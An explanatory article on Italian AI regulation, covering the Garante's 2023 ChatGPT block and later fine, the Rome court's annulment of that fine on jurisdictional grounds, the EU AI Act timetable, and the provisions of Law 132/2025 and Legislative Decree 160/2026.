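# Italian AI Law and the DIRPOLIS Institute: the ChatGPT Block, the National Strategies and Law 132/2025

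## The DIRPOLIS Institute, the Garante and the EU rules behind Italian AI law

Italian AI law consists of the statutes, government decrees and regulators' decisions through which Italy governs artificial intelligence, and nearly all of it applies alongside European Union law. Two events made it known abroad. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by cutting off access to its chatbot ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, which made Italy the first Western country to block it. In September 2025 the Italian Parliament passed Law 132/2025, the first general law on AI in any EU member state, while large parts of the EU's AI regulation, the AI Act, did not yet apply.

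Both moves drew attention in large part because Italy acted before its neighbours in fields that EU law largely harmonises. Italian lawyers have since argued about whether Italy could act alone against a foreign AI company, whether it needed its own AI law, and who should supervise AI. These arguments are hard to follow without knowing what powers each body holds and under which law.

### DIRPOLIS and the RoboLaw project

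Several of those lawyers work at DIRPOLIS, the Institute of Law, Politics and Development at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a public university in Pisa. DIRPOLIS does research in law, economics and political science, teaches postgraduates, and advises international, national and regional bodies, according to the school's *Institute of Law, Politics and Development*. It does not specialise in AI, and its members come to the subject from different branches of law.

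Andrea Bertolini, an associate professor of private law, works mainly on liability, or who pays when a robot or AI system causes harm. He directs EURA, a centre on the regulation of robotics and AI. He also sits on the board of the Ai4Industry foundation; Italy's finance ministry nominated him, according to his Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna biography. Giovanni Comandé, a full professor of private comparative law, founded the LIDER-Lab, a comparative law laboratory, and directed it from 2004 to 2024. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna credits him with research projects including Legality Attentive Data Scientists and one on "predictive jurisprudence". Erica Palmerini, a private law scholar, coordinated RoboLaw, an early European project on robots and law. Caterina Sganga works on copyright, Denise Amram on data protection and Gaetana Morgante on criminal law.

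RoboLaw ran from 1 March 2012 to 31 May 2014. Sant'Anna led the project, and the European Commission paid €1.4 million of its €1.9 million cost. The researchers wanted to find out whether existing law could cope with new robotic technologies or whether Europe needed new rules. They presented their *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* at the European Parliament in September 2014, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). They mainly recommended going case by case. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes robotics as too broad a field for anyone to say either that existing law sufficed or that all of robotics needed a "lex robotica". For surgical robots, for example, the researchers found that EU law already covered the machine's safety but not the surgeon's ability to use it, so they proposed special training, a final exam and a European certificate. They also thought that technology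 that crosses borders needed rules at European level at least. None of this favours a single national AI statute. But the project studied cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots, eleven years before Italy passed its law, and it is a stretch to read its findings as a verdict on chatbots.

### The Garante

The Garante dates from 1997 and checks that companies and public bodies handle personal data lawfully. Four members run it. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate elect two each for a single seven-year term, and the four choose a president from among themselves, according to the Italian Parliament. The chambers use a limited vote, in which each parliamentarian votes for fewer candidates than there are seats, so the opposition can normally win one. The government appoints none of the members, unlike at AgID and ACN, the two government agencies that Italy later chose as its main AI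 supervisors.

Election by Parliament has protected the Garante's independence better than it has ensured timely appointments. The members' terms ran out in the summer of 2019, and Parliament did not replace them until July 2020. In *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, Becchi (2026) counts this among at least 13 late renewals at Italy's independent authorities since 2014. Becchi blames governments for most of the waiting, but the government has no part in choosing the Garante's members, so Parliament was responsible for this delay. Guido Scorza, one of the members, resigned in early 2026, and nearly six months later, on 2 July, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, was still urging the two chambers to elect a replacement, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*.

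The Garante's strongest powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which gives every national authority the same powers. An authority can demand information, enter premises, issue reprimands, order a company to change how it processes data or to erase it, and impose fines. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority can also restrict processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it outright. The Garante's *The Italian Data Protection Authority* lists this power among its ordinary tasks. When the authority uses it urgently, before finishing its investigation, the order is a provisional limitation, which was the legal form of the ChatGPT block. Companies can challenge the Garante's decisions in the ordinary civil courts.

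All of these powers concern personal data. The Garante has no general authority to take an AI product off the market because it is unsafe or gives bad answers. In practice, this limit can make little difference, because a chatbot handles personal data whenever someone logs in or types a question about a neighbour, and a company barred from processing the data of people in Italy can hardly serve them.

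### The one-stop-shop

An authority that has a power is not always the right one to use it. Each country in principle enforces the GDPR itself, but in cross-border cases the national authorities must cooperate through what the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the "one-stop shop mechanism", under which one national authority leads on a company's cross-border processing.

Suppose a company has its European headquarters in Dublin, and a user in Milan complains to the Garante that the company is misusing her data. The Garante receives the complaint, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission runs the case as the lead authority because the company's main EU establishment is in Ireland. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including the Garante, which then has four weeks to lodge a reasoned objection. If the Irish authority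 rejects the objection, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the disagreement with a binding vote.

This suits the company, which answers to one regulator instead of regulators in 27 countries. It also avoids contradictory rulings on the same product. But authorities like the Garante must wait for a regulator abroad to act, even when the people affected live in Italy.

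An authority can avoid the wait in two ways. If a case substantially affects people in only one country, that country's authority can ask to handle it, though the lead authority may decide to keep it. In exceptional circumstances, an authority can also act at once when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The emergency measure applies only in that authority's own territory and lasts at most three months, and the authority must tell the other authorities why it acted.

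A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, but the GDPR still applies to it if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. It must normally appoint a representative in a member state, but the representative is only a point of contact, and appointing one does not give the company a lead authority. Any national authority can therefore open a case and issue orders for its own territory without invoking urgency. OpenAI was in this position in March 2023. Renting an office in Dublin would not necessarily give such a company a lead authority, because a main establishment has to be a place where the company really decides why and how it processes data.

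### The AI Act

The GDPR regulates how people's data is used, and the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates uses of AI according to how dangerous they are. Both are EU regulations, so they apply in Italy directly, without an Italian statute to bring them into effect.

The act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level consists of banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The European Commission counts nine of them. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if they meet strict requirements. It can include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or helps prepare court rulings. Providers of these systems have to assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and technical documentation, and design the system so that a human can oversee it. The third level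 requires transparency. People should know when they are talking to a machine, and providers must make AI-generated content identifiable. The fourth level covers everything else, including spam filters and video games, and faces no new rules. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in this group.

General-purpose models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT, have separate rules. Their providers must meet transparency and copyright requirements, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks.

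The timetable has changed since Italy passed its own law. The original text would have applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Its preamble gives the reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and certification arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. As of early December 2026 the position is this:

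| Date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty on AI literacy, which the 2026 amendment softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Governance rules and duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement by national authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duties for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
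| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

So the bans and the transparency duties now bind companies in Italy, but the high-risk regime, the core of the act, does not yet apply. High-risk systems already on the market when its duties start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

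The AI Act leaves member states mostly with decisions about enforcement. Each country must name at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which polices systems in use or on sale. A market surveillance authority can inspect documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, and the European Commission adds that it should be independent and impartial. Governments can give these roles to almost any public body, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act* points out. For sensitive high-risk uses in policing, border control and justice, however, they must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets comparable conditions of independence.

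Member states also write the detailed rules on penalties, within EU ceilings that reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. They may protect workers more strongly than the act does, and they decide whether their police may use real-time facial recognition in public under the act's narrow exceptions. Much of criminal law, civil liability and the organisation of public services also remains national. A country can therefore pass its own AI law on these matters, but it cannot loosen the EU's duties or set up a rival system of product approval. The preamble to the 2026 amendment warns against national laws whose supervision produces overlaps and "divergent enforcement".

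The same amendment narrowed the role of national authorities in the area where Italy first became known. It gave the AI Office central oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model. The AI Office can inspect premises, fine companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities may investigate on its behalf if it asks. The Garante still keeps its GDPR powers over data protection. As a body that protects fundamental rights, it can also obtain AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority when its work requires them.

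### Delegating laws and legislative decrees

Italy often writes the national part of such a system in two steps. Parliament first passes a delegating law (*legge delega*), which authorises the government to write legislation. Under Article 76 of the Constitution, this law must define the subject, set a time limit, and lay down principles and criteria that the government must follow. The government then drafts a legislative decree, normally sends it to parliamentary committees for an opinion, and adopts it in the Council of Ministers, after which the President of the Republic issues it. The decree has the same force as an ordinary act of Parliament. A decree-law is a separate instrument that the government adopts in an emergency without Parliament's prior approval, and it lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within 60 days.

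Italy's Personal Data Protection Code, the national law under which the Garante works alongside the GDPR, is a legislative decree (number 196 of 2003), meaning that the government wrote it under powers delegated by Parliament. This method suits long technical texts that Parliament would struggle to draft line by line. However, the opinions of parliamentary committees generally do not bind the government, so Parliament controls the result mainly through the limits it writes into the delegation. The Constitutional Court can strike down a decree that exceeds those limits, but only after someone brings the question before it, and loosely written limits leave the Court little to enforce. Some articles of Law 132/2025 set rules directly, while others delegate that task to the government, and the decrees of 2026 come from those delegations.

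## The 2023 block of ChatGPT and Italy's power to act alone

The case began with a software bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations for about nine hours on 20 March 2023. It also exposed the names, email addresses and last four card digits of some paying subscribers, and 440 of the people potentially affected were in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug that day and reported the breach to the Irish data protection authority on 23 March. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, which it registered a day later, and it assumed that the Irish authority would tell the others. Nobody notified the Garante, which opened an investigation after reading press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation 19 months later.

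### Order 112

On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed order 112 alone as a matter of urgency. The full board ratified it on 8 April. The order dealt mostly with problems other than the bug. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no privacy information to the people whose data it collected.
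- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of six grounds, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh.
- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
- OpenAI's terms restricted the service to people aged 13 or over, but it did not check anyone's age.

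The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to explain itself. Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, objected to the word "block" because the Garante had limited data processing, not shut down a service. The objection is legally correct, but in practice OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy.

In order 112, the Garante used its ordinary power to limit processing rather than the GDPR's emergency procedure. It could do this because OpenAI had no lead authority to bypass. Urgency was only the reason the president signed the order without waiting for the board.

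### Order 114 and the return of ChatGPT

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its executives met the Garante's board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante issued order 114, which offered to suspend the block if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out these conditions and two more that OpenAI could meet after the service came back.

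OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show it to users in Italy before they signed up. It had to let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT produced false information about someone, that person had to be able to have it corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, have the data erased. OpenAI could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to choose either consent or legitimate interest. It also had to ask users in Italy their age and turn away minors. By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the Garante. A plan for real age verification was due by 31 May, and the system had to be in operation by 30 September.

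None of this required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model. The Garante also let the company choose its legal basis but reserved the right to review that choice later, according to the press release on the order, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023).

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again. OpenAI had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, published a new notice and added forms for objecting to training. Its age gate was looser than the order's wording because it refused anyone who declared an age under 13 but admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed. The Garante nevertheless later counted the gate in OpenAI's favour. In September OpenAI hired Yoti, an age-checking company, to estimate users' ages from selfies or check identity documents.

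### Was the block proportionate?

The argument for the block starts with OpenAI's failures four months after launch, when ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. Its privacy policy was available only in English and did not tell non-users that OpenAI might have trained on their data. A ten-year-old could open an account without being asked her age. The Garante could see all this from the website, before any investigation. Because OpenAI had no EU office, no other authority was responsible for dealing with it on Italy's behalf. Within days, Ruben Razzante, who teaches media law at the Catholic University in Milan, welcomed the order as a well-judged halt (Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*).

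Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, makes the practical case for the block in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Within weeks, OpenAI had changed a product with a huge worldwide audience, which Christakis thinks it would not have done voluntarily. He writes that the Italian block and the investigations that followed elsewhere also pushed OpenAI and other AI companies to open European offices and publish privacy policies for Europe.

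Critics can accept all of that and still object to the remedy. A contributor to the mailing list of Nexa (2023), an internet research centre at the Polytechnic University of Turin, complained that the Garante had not explained in the order why the matter was too urgent for its board to meet. The complaint has force, because OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days before the order and the other problems dated from November. The Garante could also have started with a milder power, an order to comply by a deadline, which it used twelve days after the block to get the changes it wanted.

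OpenAI's handling of the information campaign suggests that it would not have moved as quickly without the block, though this is guesswork. Once the service was back online, OpenAI gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers and planned a video, all without first agreeing the content with the Garante. After the Garante protested, OpenAI offered radio and television messages, but the Garante found those inadequate too, and the two sides never agreed on a campaign.

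A national block also addressed only part of the problem. It kept people in Italy from giving ChatGPT new data, but OpenAI had already trained its models on text from the web, some of it about Italians who had never used ChatGPT. Someone in Paris could still ask the chatbot about a person in Milan. The new notice and objection forms did more than the block for the people described in that text.

Another complaint is that Italy acted alone. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations without cutting off the service, and on 13 April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. Italy had the legal power to go first, but a company facing 27 authorities, each free to impose its own block, can fairly complain about fragmentation. That complaint is weaker coming from OpenAI, which had launched ChatGPT across Europe without an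 establishment there.

### What the blocks achieved

Because the block affected one country and began almost overnight, economists could compare Italians with other Europeans. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University, compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about 50% relative to other European countries in the first two business days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose, which may explain part of the recovery.

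A later version of their work, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much losing ChatGPT harmed Italy, because it covers two days and one occupation, and the larger sample shows that the effect varied with experience.

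The Garante's other chatbot orders are a rough test of when a block works. In February 2023, two months before order 112, it imposed the same kind of limitation on Luka, the American company behind the virtual-friend chatbot Replika. When it fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, it found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient. On 30 January 2025 the Garante also limited data processing by the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). That order was still in force in March 2026, and Christakis describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market because it did not engage with the GDPR's requirements.

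A block therefore seems to make a company comply when it wants the Italian market and can quickly do what the regulator asks. OpenAI could write a privacy notice in two weeks, but reliable age checks took much longer. DeepSeek did not bargain at all. Blocking it may still keep some data from the company, but has not produced a compliant service.

Regulators can change how a company uses data without blocking its service. Christakis points to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which in June 2024 persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Two months later, the commission went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

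### Decision 755 and the €15 million fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT's return. The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024, heard its defence in April and adopted decision 755 on 2 November 2024. It fined the company €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 worldwide turnover, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

| Violation found | The Garante's reasons | Date it treated the violation as complete | Fine |
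| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to notify the breach | OpenAI told the Irish authority but not the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| No legal basis shown | OpenAI could not prove that it had chosen one for training before launch | 30 November 2022 | €9 million, jointly with the next two |
| Lack of transparency | The policy was in English only and did not explain training | 30 November 2022 | |
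| No age checks | Anyone could sign up, although the terms required parental permission for teenagers | 30 November 2022 | |
| Disobeying order 114 | OpenAI ran a campaign that was too small and that the Garante had not agreed | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had settled on a lawful ground for processing personal data before releasing ChatGPT. The company began documenting its reasoning on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante did not decide that training on personal data scraped from the web was unlawful. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had started to apply only once Europeans discovered the service and began using it. The Garante replied that the GDPR applied because OpenAI had decided to offer ChatGPT to everyone, which it had done by 30 November 2022. The Garante's argument is stronger, since under OpenAI's a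 company could launch a free global service and start complying only if it became popular.

The size of the fine is easier to criticise. More than a third of it was for an inadequate publicity campaign. Christakis thought the breaches were hard to dispute, but he questioned a fine close to the €20 million that Italy had imposed on Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web.

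The fine did not cover whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data, or the charge that ChatGPT generates false information about people. The Garante referred both issues to the Irish authority because OpenAI had by then acquired an Irish establishment, and it accepted that ongoing violations fell under Irish jurisdiction. It kept the five violations in the table, reasoning that they had ended before Ireland became involved. OpenAI challenged that reasoning in court.

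### The Rome judgment

The court in Rome suspended the fine on 21 March 2025, provided that OpenAI obtained a guarantee for the full €15 million. OpenAI's appeal had automatically suspended the campaign. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled decision 755 in full. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante lacked competence (the legal authority to decide the case), and did not examine the other nine.

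According to the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), the GDPR's one-stop-shop has no express rule for a company that acquires its first EU establishment during a case. The judge therefore turned to Opinion 8/2019, which the European Data Protection Board had adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide. Under the opinion, when a company from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) creates its first main establishment there, any pending case moves to the authority of the country where that establishment is located. That authority becomes the lead authority and works with the others. The switch can happen at any point until an authority adopts a final decision.

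The outcome then depended on the dates. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but on 15 February the Irish authority told OpenAI that it recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment. The Garante adopted its final decision in November. In the judge's view, the Garante should have passed the whole file to Dublin in February, as other national authorities did with theirs.

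The Garante's defence depended on its distinction between finished and continuing violations. It cited a passage where the board said its opinion mainly concerned continuing violations, and concluded that finished ones stayed with the authority already responsible for them. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". Continuing violations come up more often because they are more likely to be under investigation when a company moves.

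The judge also objected on practical grounds to making competence depend on whether a violation had ended. A court would have to examine the merits before it could decide who was entitled to examine them, and one investigation could be split between two authorities, as this one had been. Decision 755 shows that the distinction can be hard to apply consistently. The Garante treated the lack of transparency as a violation completed on launch day when establishing its competence, but as one lasting from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023 when assessing its gravity. Both dates fall before Ireland's recognition, so the inconsistency did not defeat the Garante's argument, but it supports the judge's preference for a simple cut-off.

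The Garante also argued that the rules in force when OpenAI committed the violations should apply. The judge answered that only OpenAI's circumstances had changed, not the rules. None of the exceptions applied, because the case did not affect Italy alone, the Irish authority had not declined it, and the fine was not an urgent provisional measure.

The judgment does not affect the 2023 block. OpenAI had asked the court to annul the fine and the campaign, not orders 112 and 114, and the judge did not rule on whether the block was lawful or proportionate. If anything, the reasoning supports Italy's power to act when it did. The board had written in the same opinion that a later change of lead authority does not undo what an authority did while it was competent.

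However, the judge also cited two rulings by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil cases, that tied the Garante's power to an Italian company or a stable organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither, so this passage, taken literally, would have ruled out the block as well. It probably should not carry much weight, because it is hard to reconcile with the judge's statement that the Garante lawfully opened its case in January 2024, when OpenAI also had no Italian office.

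The court made no finding on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, informed people properly or should have checked their ages.

### The enforcement gap

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the court explained why the Garante had lost authority over the case but not how Ireland could have gained it. A lead authority gets its powers from the company's establishment in its country, and the conduct in decision 755 was over before OpenAI had a recognised establishment in Ireland. OpenAI's deadline for reporting the breach expired on 23 March 2023, a day before it registered the Irish company. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority can now punish what OpenAI did around the launch.

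They use DeepSeek to illustrate the possible consequences. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company separately because it has no EU establishment. If it opened one and had it recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that authority would lose its case under the Rome court's reasoning. So would all the others, and the new lead authority might have no power over earlier conduct.

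The judge would presumably reply that the case does not disappear. In the passage the court relied on, the board expected proceedings to continue before the new lead authority, which could use the evidence already gathered. That is a fair reading of the opinion, and its wording gives little support to the Garante's distinction. But an opinion cannot give an authority powers that the GDPR withholds, and the judge did not test whether the GDPR lets Ireland punish conduct from before OpenAI's arrival. To uphold the charge of disobeying order 114, for example, the Irish authority would have to punish OpenAI for running too small a campaign in the Italian media, under another authority's order.

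It is less clear how easily other companies could copy the sequence. An establishment has to be real and lasting, and almost 11 months passed between OpenAI Ireland's registration and its recognition. But a company facing a slow investigation has that much time. The Garante took more than 19 months from block to fine, and by March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

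Christakis and Monga think the Court of Justice of the EU may have to settle whether a lead authority's competence covers the period before the company had an EU establishment. An Italian court could refer the question if the case continued. In June 2026, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* still described a Garante appeal to the Court of Cassation as possible, and it is unclear whether the Garante lodged one. For now, Italy can still block a foreign chatbot whose maker has no EU establishment, but under the Rome judgment it can lose the power to fine the company if the company sets one up before the final decision.

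## Law 132/2025 and whether Italy needed its own AI law

Giorgia Meloni's government approved an AI bill in April 2024, about a year after the ChatGPT block and before the EU published the AI Act. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025 and the Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The bill therefore went back to the Senate, which passed the final text on 17 September by 77 votes to 55, with two abstentions. The law took effect on 10 October 2025.

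The official text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), has 28 articles:

| Articles | Main contents |
| --- | --- |
| 1–6 | General principles; parental consent for under-14s who use AI; an exemption for national security |
| 7–10 | Health care: patients' right to know that AI is in use, easier use of health data for research, a national AI platform for doctors |
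| 11–12 | Work: employers must tell workers about AI; a ministry observatory |
| 13 | Lawyers, accountants and other professionals |
| 14–15 | Public offices and courts, where a human must take the decisions |
| 16–18 | A delegation on training data; lawsuits about how AI systems work go to the ordinary courts; cybersecurity |
| 19–20 | The national strategy and the supervisors |
| 21–23 | Foreign ministry pilot projects, education and sport, up to €1 billion of investment in companies |
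| 24 | Delegations to adapt Italian law to the AI Act and to write rules on crime, civil liability and policing |
| 25–26 | Copyright and criminal law |
| 27–28 | Financial and final provisions |

The €1 billion comes from an existing venture capital fund. Article 27 rules out new public spending except for the pilot projects, which get €300,000 a year for two years.

### The Commission's objections and article 3(5)

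EU countries must show the European Commission certain draft technical rules before adopting them. In November 2024 the Commission issued a detailed opinion on the Italian bill, C(2024) 7814, asking Italy to align its definitions with the AI Act and avoid overlapping duties. The original bill, for example, required media companies to mark AI-generated content, which the AI Act's transparency rules already covered. Parliament removed that rule. Its chapter still has "protection of users" in the heading, but the only remaining article is about copyright.

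Parliament also added article 3(5), under which the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. This is hard to apply because other articles do impose new duties. For example, article 13 requires accountants to tell clients about their own use of a chatbot, which the AI Act does not require.

One way to reconcile them is to read article 3(5) as covering only requirements for the technology itself, such as testing or documentation. The accountant's duty would then come from the relationship with the client. Courts will probably prefer this reading, since the alternative would leave several articles with almost no effect. But Italian rules could still conflict with EU law. The AI Act's preamble rules out national restrictions on the "use" of AI systems, as well as on their development and sale, unless the act itself authorises them. Italian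 judges must set aside any Italian rule that conflicts with the AI Act, whatever article 3(5) provides.

### The case for a national law, and against it

The best argument for Law 132/2025 is that it covers fields the AI Act leaves largely to member states, such as criminal law, the courts, the professions and health care. Article 15 of the Italian law, for instance, reserves every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence for the judge.

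Article 8 makes a more substantial change. Public bodies, non-profit organisations, research hospitals and companies working with them may reuse health data for AI research without asking patients again, once they have removed direct identifiers. They can inform patients through a general notice on a website, but they must also notify the Garante and wait 30 days, during which it can block the project. The GDPR allows national law to authorise this kind of processing, so a hospital that wanted to train a diagnostic model got permission from the Italian law that it could not get from the AI Act.

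Much of the rest is weaker. Article 3(7) "guarantees" people with disabilities full access to AI systems, but Parliament provided no money and ruled out new duties for the systems. It is hard to see what the article lets a blind user demand from a chatbot company that existing law did not. Article 4 requires parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI, which goes further than Italy's existing age limit for consent to data processing. But it does not specify how a company should check a user's age, the problem OpenAI had struggled with after the block.

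According to *Profili penalistici della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Fragasso, 2025), the law aims to provide a comprehensive framework for AI research, development and use. It can hardly do so with article 3(5) in place. The provisions that clearly change Italian law mostly amend existing codes or cover particular sectors. Italy needed national legislation for them, but it could have passed them separately, without the general principles. That would have been closer to the case-by-case approach that the RoboLaw researchers recommended in 2014.

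### Professionals, authors and deepfakes

Article 13 lets professionals use AI only to support their work, and their own intellectual effort must predominate. They must also tell clients in clear, simple and complete language which AI systems they use. A client can reasonably want to know whether a lawyer has put confidential papers into a commercial chatbot. But the duty has no minimum threshold, so a lawyer who uses AI to correct spelling appears to owe the same explanation as one who uses it to draft a contract. The article also sets no penalty, and professional bodies will have to work out how much disclosure is enough. The limit on AI's share of the work is more doubtful, because it restricts how professionals may use even low-risk systems. It could also become outdated quickly if AI does more of a job well and the professional mainly checks the result.

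Article 25 adds the word "human" to the definition of works that copyright protects. A work made with AI still qualifies if it results from the author's intellectual effort. This mostly confirms existing law. EU courts already required an author's own intellectual creation, and in 2023 the Court of Cassation held that using software to make an image did not in itself rule out copyright. An illustrator who repaints half of an AI-generated picture probably has a claim, but the new wording does not settle whether someone who writes 40 prompts and chooses the best result has contributed enough.

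The same article allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access to extract text and data with AI, under exceptions Italy had already adopted from EU law. Outside scientific research, copyright holders can opt out. Article 26 makes breaking these rules a crime, but the ordinary fine under that part of the copyright law is €51 to €2,065, a negligible amount for a large AI company.

Article 26 is the strongest argument for national legislation. It creates article 612-quater of the criminal code, which sets a prison sentence of one to five years for anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by distributing, without consent, AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or voices that could pass as genuine. The victim normally has to file a complaint, but prosecutors can act without one in some cases, such as when the victim is a child. Sending the fake to one other person can be enough (Rinaldini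 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale*), but the victim must actually have suffered harm.

Italy's 2019 crime of revenge pornography covers sexual images meant to stay private, a definition that fits AI-generated images badly. The new deepfake crime fills part of that gap. Because it requires deception, it does not cover a sexual deepfake that its author openly labels as fake, though the image may still humiliate the person shown. EU Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the publication of non-consensual sexual deepfakes, so Italy had to legislate on part of this subject anyway.

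The rest of article 26 raises penalties. Using AI becomes a general aggravating circumstance if it made a crime more insidious, hindered the victim's defence or worsened the consequences. Using AI to deceive voters now carries two to six years in prison, and using it to manipulate markets carries two to seven.

### Legislative Decree 160/2026

Parliament left other criminal rules, and all the new rules on civil liability, to the government. The Council of Ministers approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 4 August. Legislative Decree 160/2026 took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

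Part of it lets police identify people in real time from biometric data in specified cases if a judicial authority approves. At some events they may link images of faces to the identity details on tickets, and use facial recognition if someone commits a crime. The data must be deleted after seven days, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*. The draft, Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), also required a qualified person to review an AI system's output before police used it in a measure affecting someone's rights.

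Under the new article 437-bis, it is a crime for people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use a high-risk system to fail to adopt the required technical safety measures or human oversight, if the failure creates a concrete danger. Switching off the checks on a system that controls a power grid could be a crime under this article, but a missing document is not.

The sentence is one to five years if the failure endangers someone's life or safety, and two to eight if it endangers the security of the State. Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to six years in the first case and three to ten in the second. NT+ Diritto puts danger to public safety in the lower range, but Rinaldini, who worked from the draft, puts it in the higher one.

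Failing to adopt the measures through gross negligence is also a crime, but the sentence is reduced by a sixth to a third. Rinaldini welcomes the limits on the crime but fears that courts will read gross negligence too broadly. Technical standards change fast, and even a careful company can fail to foresee how a complex system will behave. If judges infer negligence from a bad outcome, engineers will in effect be criminally liable without fault, which the Italian Constitution forbids.

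The timing adds to that uncertainty, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. Unless the decree's transitional provisions delay the crime's entry into force, a court judging a failure in early 2027 would have to decide which safety measures the law already required.

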